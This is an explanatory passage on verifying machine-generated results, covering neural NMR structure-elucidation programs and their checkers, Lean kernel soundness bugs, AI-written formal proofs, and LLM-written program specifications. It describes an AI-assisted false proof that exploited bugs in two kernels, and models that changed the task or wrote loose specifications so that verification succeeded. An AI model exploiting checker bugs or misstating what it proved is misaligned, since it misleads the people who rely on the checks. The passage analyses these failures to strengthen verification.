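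Some chemists now use CASE to test a structure they have already proposed, as the team that studied lumnitzeralactone did. This is close to the check before publication that Lindsay and colleagues had recommended in 1980s terms. But Burns and colleagues still had to argue for the programs in 2019, which suggests that such checks were far from routine. A program can recheck a published structure only if the spectrum was published in enough detail. La Clair told Retraction Watch that he hoped publishers would do more to check and require spectral data, and complained of a lack of tools for publishing raw data files.

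Automation is now another reason to use such programs, because a single series of automated experiments can produce more spectra than a chemist can interpret, as Kotlyarov and colleagues observe. The chemist usually knows which compound the reaction should have produced, so the task is to confirm one structure rather than find it among millions. DFT is too slow to check every product this way.

DP5q, their new version of DP5, replaces the DFT calculation with a neural network trained on the measured spectra of 22,248 molecules. For each carbon, the network predicts 99 percentiles of the possible shift, which show both the most likely value and the uncertainty. A measured shift near the middle of this range gets a high score, and the molecule's score is the geometric mean of its carbons' scores. This reduces months of computer time to seconds.

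Kotlyarov and colleagues tested DP5q on 24 corrected structures, including those from the 2022 study. It scored the right structure above the wrong one in 22 cases, or in all 24 when it used several conformers. Comparing the average errors alone gave the right answer in 23, so this test shows little benefit from the more complicated score. The test also only compares two structures, whereas DP5 was designed to judge one structure alone. In a larger test closer to that purpose, with 5,000 right pairs and 5,614 wrong pairs with the same molecular formula, DP5q separated right from wrong much more clearly than the average error did.

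The network is faster but less independent, because it learned from a public collection of spectra and can inherit its mistakes, as the older tables could. Kotlyarov and colleagues used DFT to clean the training data, removing molecules whose calculated and measured shifts differed by more than 50 ppm. This catches gross errors, but a wrong structure like the one first published for hexacyclinol could stay in the data, because its shifts may differ from those of the right structure by much less.

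## 2023 to 2026: neural generators replace exhaustive lists of structures

DP5q uses a neural network to predict a spectrum from a structure. Since about 2023, researchers have also trained networks to predict a structure directly from a spectrum. These networks learn from examples which structures tend to go with which spectra. They then generate a few likely structures, whereas CONGEN or surge would list every structure that fits a set of constraints.

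### How a network proposes a structure

Training starts with a large collection of molecules, often hundreds of thousands, each paired with its spectra. It gradually changes the network's millions of adjustable numbers so that the network gives the right molecule a higher probability for each spectrum.

Many of these networks are language models trained on molecules instead of sentences. They write a structure as text, one symbol at a time. In a common notation called SMILES, ethanol is CCO and dimethyl ether is COC. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next symbol, given the spectrum and the symbols so far. Suppose that, for some spectrum of C₂H₆O, the first symbol is C, and the second is C with probability 0.9 or O with probability 0.1. The formula then determines the third symbol, so on average nine out of ten draws give ethanol and one gives dimethyl ether.

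Other networks use diffusion, a method better known from image generators. They start from a random arrangement of atoms or bonds and turn it into a molecule in many small steps. At each step, they estimate the finished molecule's structure.

The time a neural generator takes depends very little on how many isomers exist, whereas Surge takes longer the more there are. *Atomic Diffusion Models for Small Molecule Structure Elucidation from NMR Spectra* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger version of the program ChefNMR took nine hours on one graphics processor to work through 10,952 natural products, or about three seconds each.

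### What a missing structure means

The 1974 completeness proof let a CONGEN user conclude that a structure missing from the list must violate a constraint. A structure may be missing from a neural generator's output only because the network gave it a low probability. If that probability is 1% per draw, ten draws have a 90% chance of missing the structure, and it takes about 460 draws to cut that chance below 1%. A user who doesn't know the right structure can't look up its probability, so they can't tell how many draws are enough. SENECA's random search had a similar weakness.

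A neural generator can miss the right structure even when its input is correct. In *NMIRacle* (2025), Ottomano, Li and Ganose trained a network to write a molecule's structure from counts of the fragments it contains, using a vocabulary of 991 fragments, before training it on spectra. On 10,000 new molecules, the network ranked the right structure first 70% of the time and among its first 15 candidates 86% of the time. For the other 14%, the right structure was missing from those 15 even though every fragment count was correct. An exhaustive generator given the same counts and the molecular formula would certainly have included it, though possibly in a very long list.

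### Top-1 and top-10 accuracy

Researchers usually report two figures for a neural generator. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test molecules for which the highest-ranked candidate is correct, and top-10 accuracy is the share for which the correct structure is among the first ten candidates.

On simulated spectra of natural products, ChefNMR has a top-1 accuracy of 40% and a top-10 accuracy of about 66%. The "over 65%" in the paper's abstract is the top-10 figure. Out of 100 natural products, the right structure is the first candidate for roughly 40, among the other nine candidates for 26, and not among the ten for 34. A checker that accepted every right structure and rejected every wrong one could raise correct answers from 40 to 66, and it would reject all ten candidates for the other 34. A checker that only ranks the candidates would put a wrong structure first in those 34 cases.

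Both figures are averages over a test set, so they can mislead a chemist whose molecule is unlike most of the set. Chemists most need help with large molecules that have new scaffolds (the rings and the links between them), and ChefNMR did worse both on new scaffolds and on large molecules. About a quarter of the natural products in its test had a scaffold that did not occur in the training data. For these, the smaller version of ChefNMR had a top-10 accuracy of 40%, compared with about 73% for the rest. ChefNMR missed the right structure for 30% of the molecules with up to 20 atoms besides hydrogen, 77% of those with 81 to 100, and all 15 of those with more than 100.

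### Three generators and how they rank candidates

ChefNMR takes the one-dimensional hydrogen and carbon spectra and the molecular formula. It places the formula's atoms at random positions in space and moves them in 50 steps to form a molecule. Ordinary chemical software then determines the bonds from the distances between the atoms. ChefNMR does not predict a candidate's spectrum and compare it with the measured one. Xiong and colleagues suggest adding a component that estimates how reliable each answer is.

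*DiffNMR* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies diffusion to the molecular graph instead of to positions in space. It starts from a random graph and changes the atoms and bonds over 500 steps. It produces several candidates, which a rescoring component then ranks. This component converts the spectrum and each candidate into lists of numbers and scores each candidate by how similar its list is to the spectrum's. Yang and colleagues trained the component on pairs of molecules and spectra, so that a spectrum's list would resemble that of its own molecule and differ from those of other molecules.

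The rescoring raised top-1 accuracy from 36% to 53% for molecules with up to 25 non-hydrogen atoms when no formula was given. Starting the diffusion from a similar molecule in the training set, instead of from a random graph, raised it further to 58%.

The rescoring is not an independent check, however. The rescoring model was trained on the same simulated spectra as the generator, and the part of the generator that reads spectra began as a copy of the part used for rescoring. If the original cannot distinguish two spectra, the copy probably can't either. Rescoring is also harder in use than in training, because most of the wrong molecules in training were unrelated to the right one, while a generator's wrong candidates are often similar to it. For molecules of this size, 60% of DiffNMR's wrong first choices shared with the right structure at least half of the structural features found in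 either molecule.

NMIRacle also uses the infrared spectrum, which records the frequencies of light that a molecule's bonds absorb, and it does not need the molecule's formula. The network first learns to write structures from fragments, then from spectra. NMIRacle ranks its candidates by the average probability that the network assigned to their symbols. If the network has wrongly learned to associate a signal with a certain ring, it will both propose structures with that ring and rank them highly.

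### A program that still predicts spectra

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NMR-Solver*, describe a program that keeps the explicit comparison between predicted and measured spectra. It relies on NMRNet, a neural network that predicts chemical shifts from a structure with an average error of about 1.1 ppm for carbon and 0.18 ppm for hydrogen. The program works as follows:

1. Search a database of 106 million known molecules, whose shifts NMRNet predicted in advance, for those that best match the measured spectrum.
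2. Cut these molecules into fragments and look for pairs of fragments whose combined shifts match the spectrum. At this stage each atom keeps the shift it had in its original molecule, which is fast and usually close enough.
3. Predict the shifts of the best new molecules properly with NMRNet and compare them with the measured ones.
4. Put the best matches back into the pool and repeat.

The second step lets the program find compounds that are not in the database. When Jin and colleagues removed the right structure from the molecules found in the first step, top-1 accuracy on measured spectra fell only from 53% to 51%.

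The search is not exhaustive. The fragments can be paired in more than a billion ways, but the program examines at most 200,000 pairs more closely and keeps about 1,000 molecules. A structure may be missing because the program never collected the right fragments or discarded them too early.

NMR-Solver gives a warning when no candidate fits the measured spectrum well. Jin and colleagues found that the right structure was more likely to be among the ten candidates when their predicted spectra were more similar to the measured one. Even a similarity of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match, corresponded to only about a 50% chance that the right structure was among the ten.

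The program also proposed a structure for a compound that chemists in the group's own laboratory had been unable to identify, and two-dimensional NMR and a precise mass measurement confirmed it. For two other compounds, whose structures other chemists had published incorrectly, it found the corrected structures, which matched the spectra much better than the original ones.

### Simulated and measured spectra

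Yang et al. and Ottomano et al. tested their programs only on spectra that other software had simulated from known structures. ChefNMR and NMR-Solver were also tested on measured spectra.

| Program | Test | Top-1 | Top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChefNMR | Simulated: 10,952 natural products | 40% | 66% |
| ChefNMR | Measured: 238 simple molecules | 56% | 70% |
| ChefNMR | Measured: 23,457 molecules, carbon spectra only | 21% | 37% |
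| DiffNMR | Simulated: up to 25 atoms besides hydrogen, with formula | 62% | 75% |
| NMIRacle | Simulated: up to 35 atoms besides hydrogen, with infrared | 48% | 61% |
| NMR-Solver | Simulated: 1,000 molecules | 67% | 90% |
| NMR-Solver | Measured: about 450 reaction products | 32% | 54% |
| NMR-Solver | The same products, ignoring stereochemistry | 53% | 67% |

The table is a poor way to decide which program is best, because the molecules, inputs and scoring differ. For example, ChefNMR's results ignore stereochemistry, while NMR-Solver's simulated test required it to be correct.

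Jin and colleagues made a better comparison by running NMR-Solver and an earlier program, NMR-to-Structure, on the same measured spectra. NMR-to-Structure is a language model that Marvin Alberts and colleagues introduced in 2023 and trained on simulated spectra. On simulated spectra, both programs had a top-1 accuracy of 67%. Jin and colleagues then collected measured spectra of about 450 compounds from 2024 articles in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society*. With stereochemistry counted, as in the simulated test, NMR-Solver was right on 32% and NMR-to-Structure on 11%. When stereochemistry was ignored, the figures were 53% and 14%.

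The new molecules may have been harder than the simulated ones, which would explain part of the fall for both programs but not why NMR-to-Structure fell so much further. Jin and colleagues attribute this to idealised training data. A simulated hydrogen spectrum shows exactly how each signal splits, but the published spectra described about 41% of the hydrogen signals only as "m", for multiplet, which gives no usable detail about the splitting. NMR-Solver relies mainly on the positions of the signals. This was a handicap when the programs were given only simulated hydrogen spectra, where it scored 23% and NMR-to-Structure scored 55%. Its advantage on measured spectra may therefore be due as much to its reliance on signal positions as to its explicit check.

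ChefNMR's results also suggest that simulated hydrogen spectra are a poor substitute for real ones. Xiong and colleagues simulated the spectra of the 238 simple molecules and compared them with the measured spectra. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.74 for carbon but only 0.17 for hydrogen. For the molecules that ChefNMR got wrong, the hydrogen average was 0.12. The hydrogen scores are lower partly because the comparison divided those spectra into 10,000 points and the carbon spectra into only 80, so a slightly misplaced peak lowers the hydrogen score much more.

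Researchers use simulated spectra because there are not enough measured ones. The open NMR database nmrshiftdb2 held 70,026 measured spectra and 396,583 calculated ones in December 2025, according to Aurich and Schymanski (2026) in *Advances and perspectives in computer-assisted structure elucidation*. The patent-based collection used to train DiffNMR and NMIRacle has simulated spectra for about 790,000 molecules.

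### How shared training data hides an error

Suppose that molecules A and B are isomers whose spectra differ noticeably at only one carbon. An instrument would measure this carbon at 140 ppm in A and 150 ppm in B. The simulation software swaps these values because A and B contain similar, unusual rings that it handles badly. Researchers use the software's spectra to train both a generator and a checker.

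A chemist now measures a sample of A and finds the signal at 140 ppm. The generator has learned to associate 140 ppm with B, so it proposes B. The checker has learned the same association and accepts B. If A is also on the list, the checker ranks it lower because it predicts A's signal at 150 ppm. The two programs' agreement shows only that they had the same training data.

A test on simulated spectra would not reveal the mistake, because the test spectrum of A would have its signal at 150 ppm. Both programs would choose A, and the researchers would count the answer as right. A quantum-chemical calculation might reveal the mistake, because its errors have other causes. But nobody will run that calculation on A if the generator never proposes A.

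MestReNova simulated the NMR spectra for DiffNMR, NMIRacle and NMR-to-Structure, and for the version of ChefNMR that Xiong and colleagues tested on measured spectra. If several of these programs propose the same structure, a chemist should not treat their agreement as independent confirmation. NMR-Solver is more independent of the others because its shifts come from NMRNet. Its result on the simulated benchmark is also more informative in one respect, because one program produced the test spectra and another checked the answers.

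In NMR-Solver, however, the generator and the checker share NMRNet, which supplies the shifts for the database search, for the fragments and for the final comparison. Jin and colleagues describe a failure on a strained molecule, one whose bonds are forced away from their usual angles. NMRNet predicted its shifts badly, and NMR-Solver ranked a wrong structure higher because that structure's predicted shifts were closer to the measured ones. Heuristic DENDRAL had the same weakness when its planner and PREDICTOR used the same rules from the same chemists. Recalculating the shifts of the best candidates with DFT would make the final check more independent.

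### Joining a neural network to an exhaustive generator

According to Aurich and Schymanski, chemists typically use networks that interpret NMR spectra to supplement exhaustive generators, not to replace them. DeepSAT, for example, identifies likely features of a molecule, such as its scaffold, from a two-dimensional spectrum. A chemist can use these features to guide or constrain an exhaustive search.

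An older program, MOLGEN-MS, made this connection automatically. Statistical classifiers estimated from a mass spectrum which fragments were present or absent. If an estimate passed a threshold the user had set, the program put the fragment on a list of required or forbidden fragments, much like GOODLIST and BADLIST. MOLGEN then generated every structure that met these constraints. Classifiers based on a larger library of spectra improved the results notably, but Aurich and Schymanski know of only a handful of applications.

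This arrangement restores the argument by elimination, provided that the predicted constraints are true. NMIRacle's network also predicts which fragments a molecule contains, and with all three kinds of simulated spectra, 92% of the fragments it predicted were present. If a user required ten predicted fragments, and their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were present would be 43%. Forbidding every fragment that the network did not predict would be riskier, because it missed 18% of those present. The network was less accurate on rare fragments. On a combined measure of both kinds of error, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.87 overall but 0.43 when every fragment counted equally, however rare. A user could require only the few most certain fragments, or let the generator ignore a limited number of constraints, as Structure Elucidator does.

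The two kinds of generator could also check each other. If a neural generator proposes a structure that is not on an exhaustive generator's complete list, the structure must violate at least one of the constraints used to make the list. If its predicted spectrum fits much better than anything on the list, the chemist has good reason to suspect that a constraint it violates is false. A chemist who likes a neural generator's answer could also run an exhaustive program to see which other structures fit the same data. Lindsay and colleagues checked chemists' answers in a dozen published papers this way.

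General-purpose language models could take over some of the chemist's work. Ottomano and colleagues mention MolPuzzle, a 2024 benchmark that divides structure elucidation into steps such as interpreting spectra and assembling functional groups. A model that can interpret spectra could write constraints for an exhaustive program, which would then list every structure that satisfies them. A chemist could read and question each constraint, which is harder to do when a network goes straight from a spectrum to a structure.

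### What chemists use in 2026

Aurich and Schymanski still call CASE "powerful yet underused". Most chemists want to identify known compounds, which they can do by searching a database. Those who want to find new structures have dozens of programs to choose from, but many are closed or no longer available, and there is no agreed way to choose between them. Aurich and Schymanski did not compare the programs' accuracy because there are no standard benchmarks and few published performance figures.

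They also observe that scientists are "rarely satisfied" with a count of all the structures that could fit their data. In one series of formulas, they found 12,783 possible isomers with seven carbons, and a large database of environmental chemicals contained 40 of them. A neural generator's short ranked list is easier to work with, which may be part of its appeal, but a structure's absence from that list does not mean that the data have excluded it.

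Progress has been slower for mass spectra, which contain less information. MSNovelist, a neural generator from 2022, generated the right structure for 45% of its test spectra and ranked it first for 25%. Few entrants in CASMI, a series of contests in identifying molecules from mass spectra, generated structures, because searching a database worked better. Aurich and Schymanski are not sure that better programs would be widely used, since routine laboratories still have trouble identifying compounds that are already in the databases.

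## 2024 to 2026: AI proofs checked by small proof-checking programs

Unlike any measurement of a molecule, a program that confirms every step of a mathematical proof is a sound checker. For decades, using one took a lot of work because people had to write out every step in a form a computer could read. In 2026, AI systems wrote out the steps for some of the longest proofs in mathematics.

### How Lean checks a proof

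A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Lean's shared library, mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

Here is a small Lean theorem with a two-line proof:

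```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A := by
  have hb : B := h.right
  exact ⟨hb, h.left⟩
```

The top line is the statement being proved. For any two claims A and B, if h is a proof of "A and B", then "B and A" holds. The first line of the proof takes the right half of h, which is a proof of B, and names it hb. The second line pairs hb with the left half of h, a proof of A.

Lean treats each claim as a type and each proof of it as an object of that type. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lean checks a proof. Lean runs the two lines as instructions for building such an object, called a proof term, and passes the term to a small program called the kernel. The kernel works out the term's type with a few fixed rules. Since h has the type A ∧ B, its left half has the type A and its right half the type B. Putting the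 right half first gives a pair of type B ∧ A, which matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the left half came first, the pair would have the type A ∧ B and the kernel would reject it. The kernel checks a proof of a million lines in the same way, with many more steps.

Only the kernel has to be correct. The programs that build proof terms can be large, buggy or even malicious, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. This principle is called the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who designed Automath, an early proof assistant.

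The criterion also allows a separately written kernel to recheck a finished proof, which Lean can export to a file. The main such kernel is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, Rust. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that a bug in one kernel would hopefully not be in the other.

A user also needs to check that the proof is complete. Lean lets people write "sorry" in place of an unfinished proof, as overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* does with the theorem that 2 = 2. They can also add axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. A tool called Comparator deals with both problems. The user puts the statement in one file and the proof in another, and lists the axioms the proof may use, according to Comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index.

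### What AI systems proved in 2026

Before AI could do this work, people wrote the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. According to Hales, the proof took about 20 working years to write and is about 500,000 lines long.

On 4 September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in 1995, in 129 pages that took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the model Claude worked largely by itself for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been leading a project to formalize a more modern proof. His post *FLT* (2026), on his blog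 Xena, explains that Claude instead followed a 1995 account of Wiles's original argument. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced a formal proof of the theorem by November.

Mathematicians already knew that Fermat's Last Theorem was true, but the theorem OpenAI published four days later, with a Lean proof, was new. It shows that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the proof. In November Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Breitner describes how the community rushed to check it. In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional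 Poincaré conjecture by constructing four-dimensional spaces that match an ordinary sphere continuously but never smoothly. The main result has a Lean proof, according to *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026).

The largest of these projects checked an old theorem, the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists them and states that the list is complete. DENDRAL's developers proved something similar about their generator, that it missed no molecule. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof of the classification, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's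 staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

The work exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were misprints, mistakes in tables or missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were serious enough for Axiom to single out. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, writes that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (2026), in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩*, traces the flaw to a claim, in a 1986 proof by Walter, that fails for the group PSL₂(49). Axiom's team and the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon closed the gap with a new theorem.

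The published classification was correct, but the argument for it had gaps. The same was true of many of the chemistry papers that Lindsay and colleagues checked with CONGEN.

### Bugs in the kernel

Lean's kernel is itself a program, and in July 2026 people found two ways to make it accept false theorems. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, exploiting it required running malicious code in the same process as the kernel. Such code could already be used to cheat in simpler ways, and Comparator was not affected.

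The second bug was worse. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody has found a counterexample. Kumar's proof contained no "sorry", and it passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda.

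De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains how the disproof got past both checkers. For certain complicated definitions, Lean's kernel creates a simpler helper definition and checks that instead. If the helper didn't use one of the original arguments, the kernel never checked that argument. Nanoda did check it, but the older version had an unrelated bug that made it accept some expressions with a wrong type name. The disproof put such an expression in the argument that Lean's kernel didn't check. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later.

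A second checker with unrelated errors gives strong protection only when wrong candidates are produced without regard to the checkers' weaknesses. Someone who knows of a bug in each kernel can write a single proof that exploits both, however unrelated the bugs are. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug, which nanoda's developers had fixed a week earlier. In their notice of the fix, Lean's developers (2026) therefore advised anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

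A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's own kernel because its author had copied the faulty part from that kernel. The structure generators MOLGEN and enu could share a mistake in the same way.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that checking proofs with a second kernel is worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares the stored proofs that such checkers need to a spare car that is towed along but turns out not to work when the first car breaks down. Isabelle follows an older design in which only the rules of inference can create a theorem, so the program doesn't need to store the whole proof.

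Two days later de Moura published counter-evidence. An OpenAI system specialised in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. This shows that Lean's kernel and nanoda often fail in different places. But people had gone looking for these bugs, so they are not quite the cases Paulson had in mind, where a checker catches a false proof that someone believed.

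A bug outside the kernel can also mislead a user. A screenshot in Ilunga's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) appears to show Lean approving a tiny, meaningless proof of the theorem. The bug was in the function that extracts pieces of text.

### Proving that a checker is right

One answer to kernel bugs is to prove that a checker accepts only valid proofs. *Lean4Lean (2024)* describes the first steps towards such a proof for the Lean4Lean checker, and this work had already exposed one soundness bug in Lean. But as of July 2026, the proof did not yet cover the kind of definition that Kumar's disproof exploited.

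Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, finished another verified checker first. He supervised Claude as it wrote con-leche and a proof that con-leche is consistent. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts describes something that exists in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. A contradiction describes nothing, so con-leche can't accept one if set theory is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche checks all of mathlib in about 100 seconds.

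The proof about con-leche relies on the official Lean kernel, which checked it. The kernel is unlikely to have missed an honest mistake in the proof, because the bugs of July 2026 required specially constructed input. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program is a more realistic concern. Breitner therefore had an AI translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. The two versions depend on different compilers, though they would share any mistake in the algorithm, which is the part the proof covers.

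Since October, users have been able to recheck a project with Lean's kernel and four others by running a single command. The largest AI proofs are the hardest to recheck this way. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, while one recent project has more than 50 million, and de Moura says that the current method for external kernels will not scale to the libraries people are now planning. Even an ordinary check of Anthropic's proof quickly ran out of memory on Buzzard's own machine, and Anthropic had to lend him a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

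So far, Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to.

### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

A perfect kernel would still check only the statement it receives. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
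```

Fermat's Last Theorem is false in Lean if it is stated as "aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c if n is at least 3", because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement, and people would eventually recheck the statement when no proof was found.

A mistake is more dangerous when it makes the statement easier to prove. Goldbach's conjecture, which is still an open problem, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone writes the condition p + q = n as (p + q) − n = 0. The two are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but in Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. For n = 20, p = q = 3 therefore satisfies the condition, because 6 − 20 counts as 0. The same pair works for every even number from 6 upwards.

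Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a misstatement of this kind and proved it. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because it was a valid proof of what he had written. More kernels would not have caught the error, because they would all have checked the same statement. An arithmetic test exposed it. The pair added up to the right total for only one of the 999,998 even numbers he tested.

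OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 shows how a reader who sees "checked in Lean" but doesn't open the file could be misled, even if nobody intends it. Buzzard looked at the 290 theorems that came with Lean code and found that in about 38 cases (13%), the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper's main theorem is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had published the code as an accompaniment to the papers and never claimed that it proved every main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that some of the formal proofs were unfinished.

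Opening the file is not always enough, because a statement can depend on many definitions, and an error in any of them changes what the theorem means. Axiom's statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. They include the 26 sporadic groups, the simple groups that belong to none of the infinite families. By November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it.

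The checked proof is itself evidence that the definitions are right. If a mistake in a definition had replaced one of the sporadic groups with something else, the list would be missing a simple group, so the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But the proof can't rule out a definition so loose that it covers extra groups. That would make the theorem easier to prove, and the kernel would still accept a proof. People would have to find such a mistake by reading the definitions or testing them on known groups.

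Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with the Lean version and found that the two do not correspond. This doesn't undermine the theorem, because any valid proof of a correct statement is enough. But the Lean check doesn't establish that the written argument is sound, and mathematicians read that argument to understand why the theorem is true. An AI system that translates a flawed argument into Lean can repair or replace it along the way, and checking the proof in the kernel won't show that it did.

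They also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This is a worst-case result. A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare one theorem with its formal statement quite easily, as Buzzard points out, provided the definitions come from a library people have checked.

### Proofs about programs

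The same approach can show that a computer program does what it should. The specification usually consists of a precondition, which the input must meet, and a postcondition, which the result must meet. A program called a verifier tries to prove that whenever the input meets the precondition, the code produces a result that meets the postcondition.

Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, tested language models on 303 C functions. VeriFast verifies code that rearranges data in memory, and it needs a lot of guidance. For example, a 16-line function that adds a value to the end of a list needs 34 lines of hints and supporting definitions. The researchers described each function's purpose in three ways and gave every version to three models, producing 2,727 outputs. VeriFast verified 855 of them, or 31%.

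The other 69% may include correct programs. When the researchers repaired a sample of 50 failures by hand, they found that 94% of the errors came from the models' poor knowledge of verifiers like VeriFast, such as their syntax or rules about memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, did best, so newer models may well do better.

A verified function also may not do what someone wanted. In the list example, the precondition is that the input is a list without loops, and the postcondition is that the result is one too, but neither mentions the new value. A function that ignored the value and returned the old list unchanged would meet both conditions, and VeriFast could verify it. The proof is still useful because it shows that the function never reads memory it shouldn't and never leaks any, which are common and dangerous faults in C.

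The models also sometimes changed the task. They preserved the behaviour of the original code in 91% of cases and the meaning of the preconditions and postconditions in 92%. In the rest, a successful verification could apply to a different function or specification from the original. Fan and colleagues found these changes by reading the outputs, since VeriFast has no access to what the user originally meant.

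Before relying on AI-written specifications, people need to know how often those specifications capture the intended behaviour. Verifying a correct program against a specification doesn't show this, because the program would also satisfy a specification that is too loose. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the task of writing a specification with a HumanEval exercise in which a program must sort the items at every third position of a list, starting with the first, and leave the others alone. The paper's specification requires the output to contain the same items as the input, keep the other positions unchanged, and have the items at every third position in order.

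Suppose a model left out the first condition. For the input 9, 1, 4, 2, the right output is 2, 1, 4, 9, but 0, 1, 4, 0 would also pass because the 1 and the 4 stay in place and the two zeros are in order. A program that overwrote every third item with zero would satisfy this specification for every list.

Yang and colleagues therefore tested the specifications directly. For each of HumanEval's 164 exercises, they collected an average of about 756 correct input-output pairs, and ten pairs with a wrong output, made by introducing small faults into correct programs. A specification passed if a model could prove, in the proof assistant Rocq, that the specification accepted all the correct pairs, and could not prove that it accepted any of the wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 46 passing specifications (28%). DeepSeek-V3.1 had two (1%).

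Many of the AI-written specifications may have failed because the proofs were too hard for the model, so the share that captured what was meant could be well above 28%. Yang and colleagues had also written their own specification for every exercise, and experts had reviewed them. Even with these, the best model could complete the proofs for the correct pairs in only 50 of the 164 exercises. On the other hand, some of the AI-written specifications that passed may still be too loose. Ten wrong outputs can't represent every possible mistake, and a model could judge that a specification rejected a wrong output without having to prove it.

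A person can write the specification and leave everything else to an AI system. Stein and colleagues did this for planning problems. In one, a man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, where he has to tighten some nuts. The spanners lie along the way, and each works only once. The researchers wanted a program that solves every problem of this kind, whatever the number of nuts and spanners. Earlier AI-written programs had solved all the test problems, but only a person's analysis could show that they would solve the rest. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the programs along with proofs that they always work. Lean's kernel accepted the proofs for 12 of 13 types of problem.

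Each proof applies to the program itself, whereas the 1974 proof for DENDRAL covered only the algorithm. But like CONGEN's guarantee, each proof holds only under the constraints that people supplied. If those people had mistakenly specified that there is never more than one nut, a program that tightened one nut and stopped would have passed.

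## 2024 to 2026: AI output checked by tests, solvers and other models

A program that must solve every planning problem of a certain type, like those in Stein and colleagues' experiment, needs a proof, but a single plan is much easier to check. In the puzzle Blocksworld, a robot hand moves blocks one at a time, and it may pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. If block A is on block B, a plan that starts by picking up B breaks the rules. A program called VAL follows the plan action by action to find such mistakes, then checks whether the final arrangement is the goal. VAL is a sound checker because it never passes a plan that breaks the stated rules or misses the stated goal.

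Few other kinds of AI output have a checker this good, so people rely on partial tests or on the opinion of another model.

### A model that proposes plans and a validator that decides

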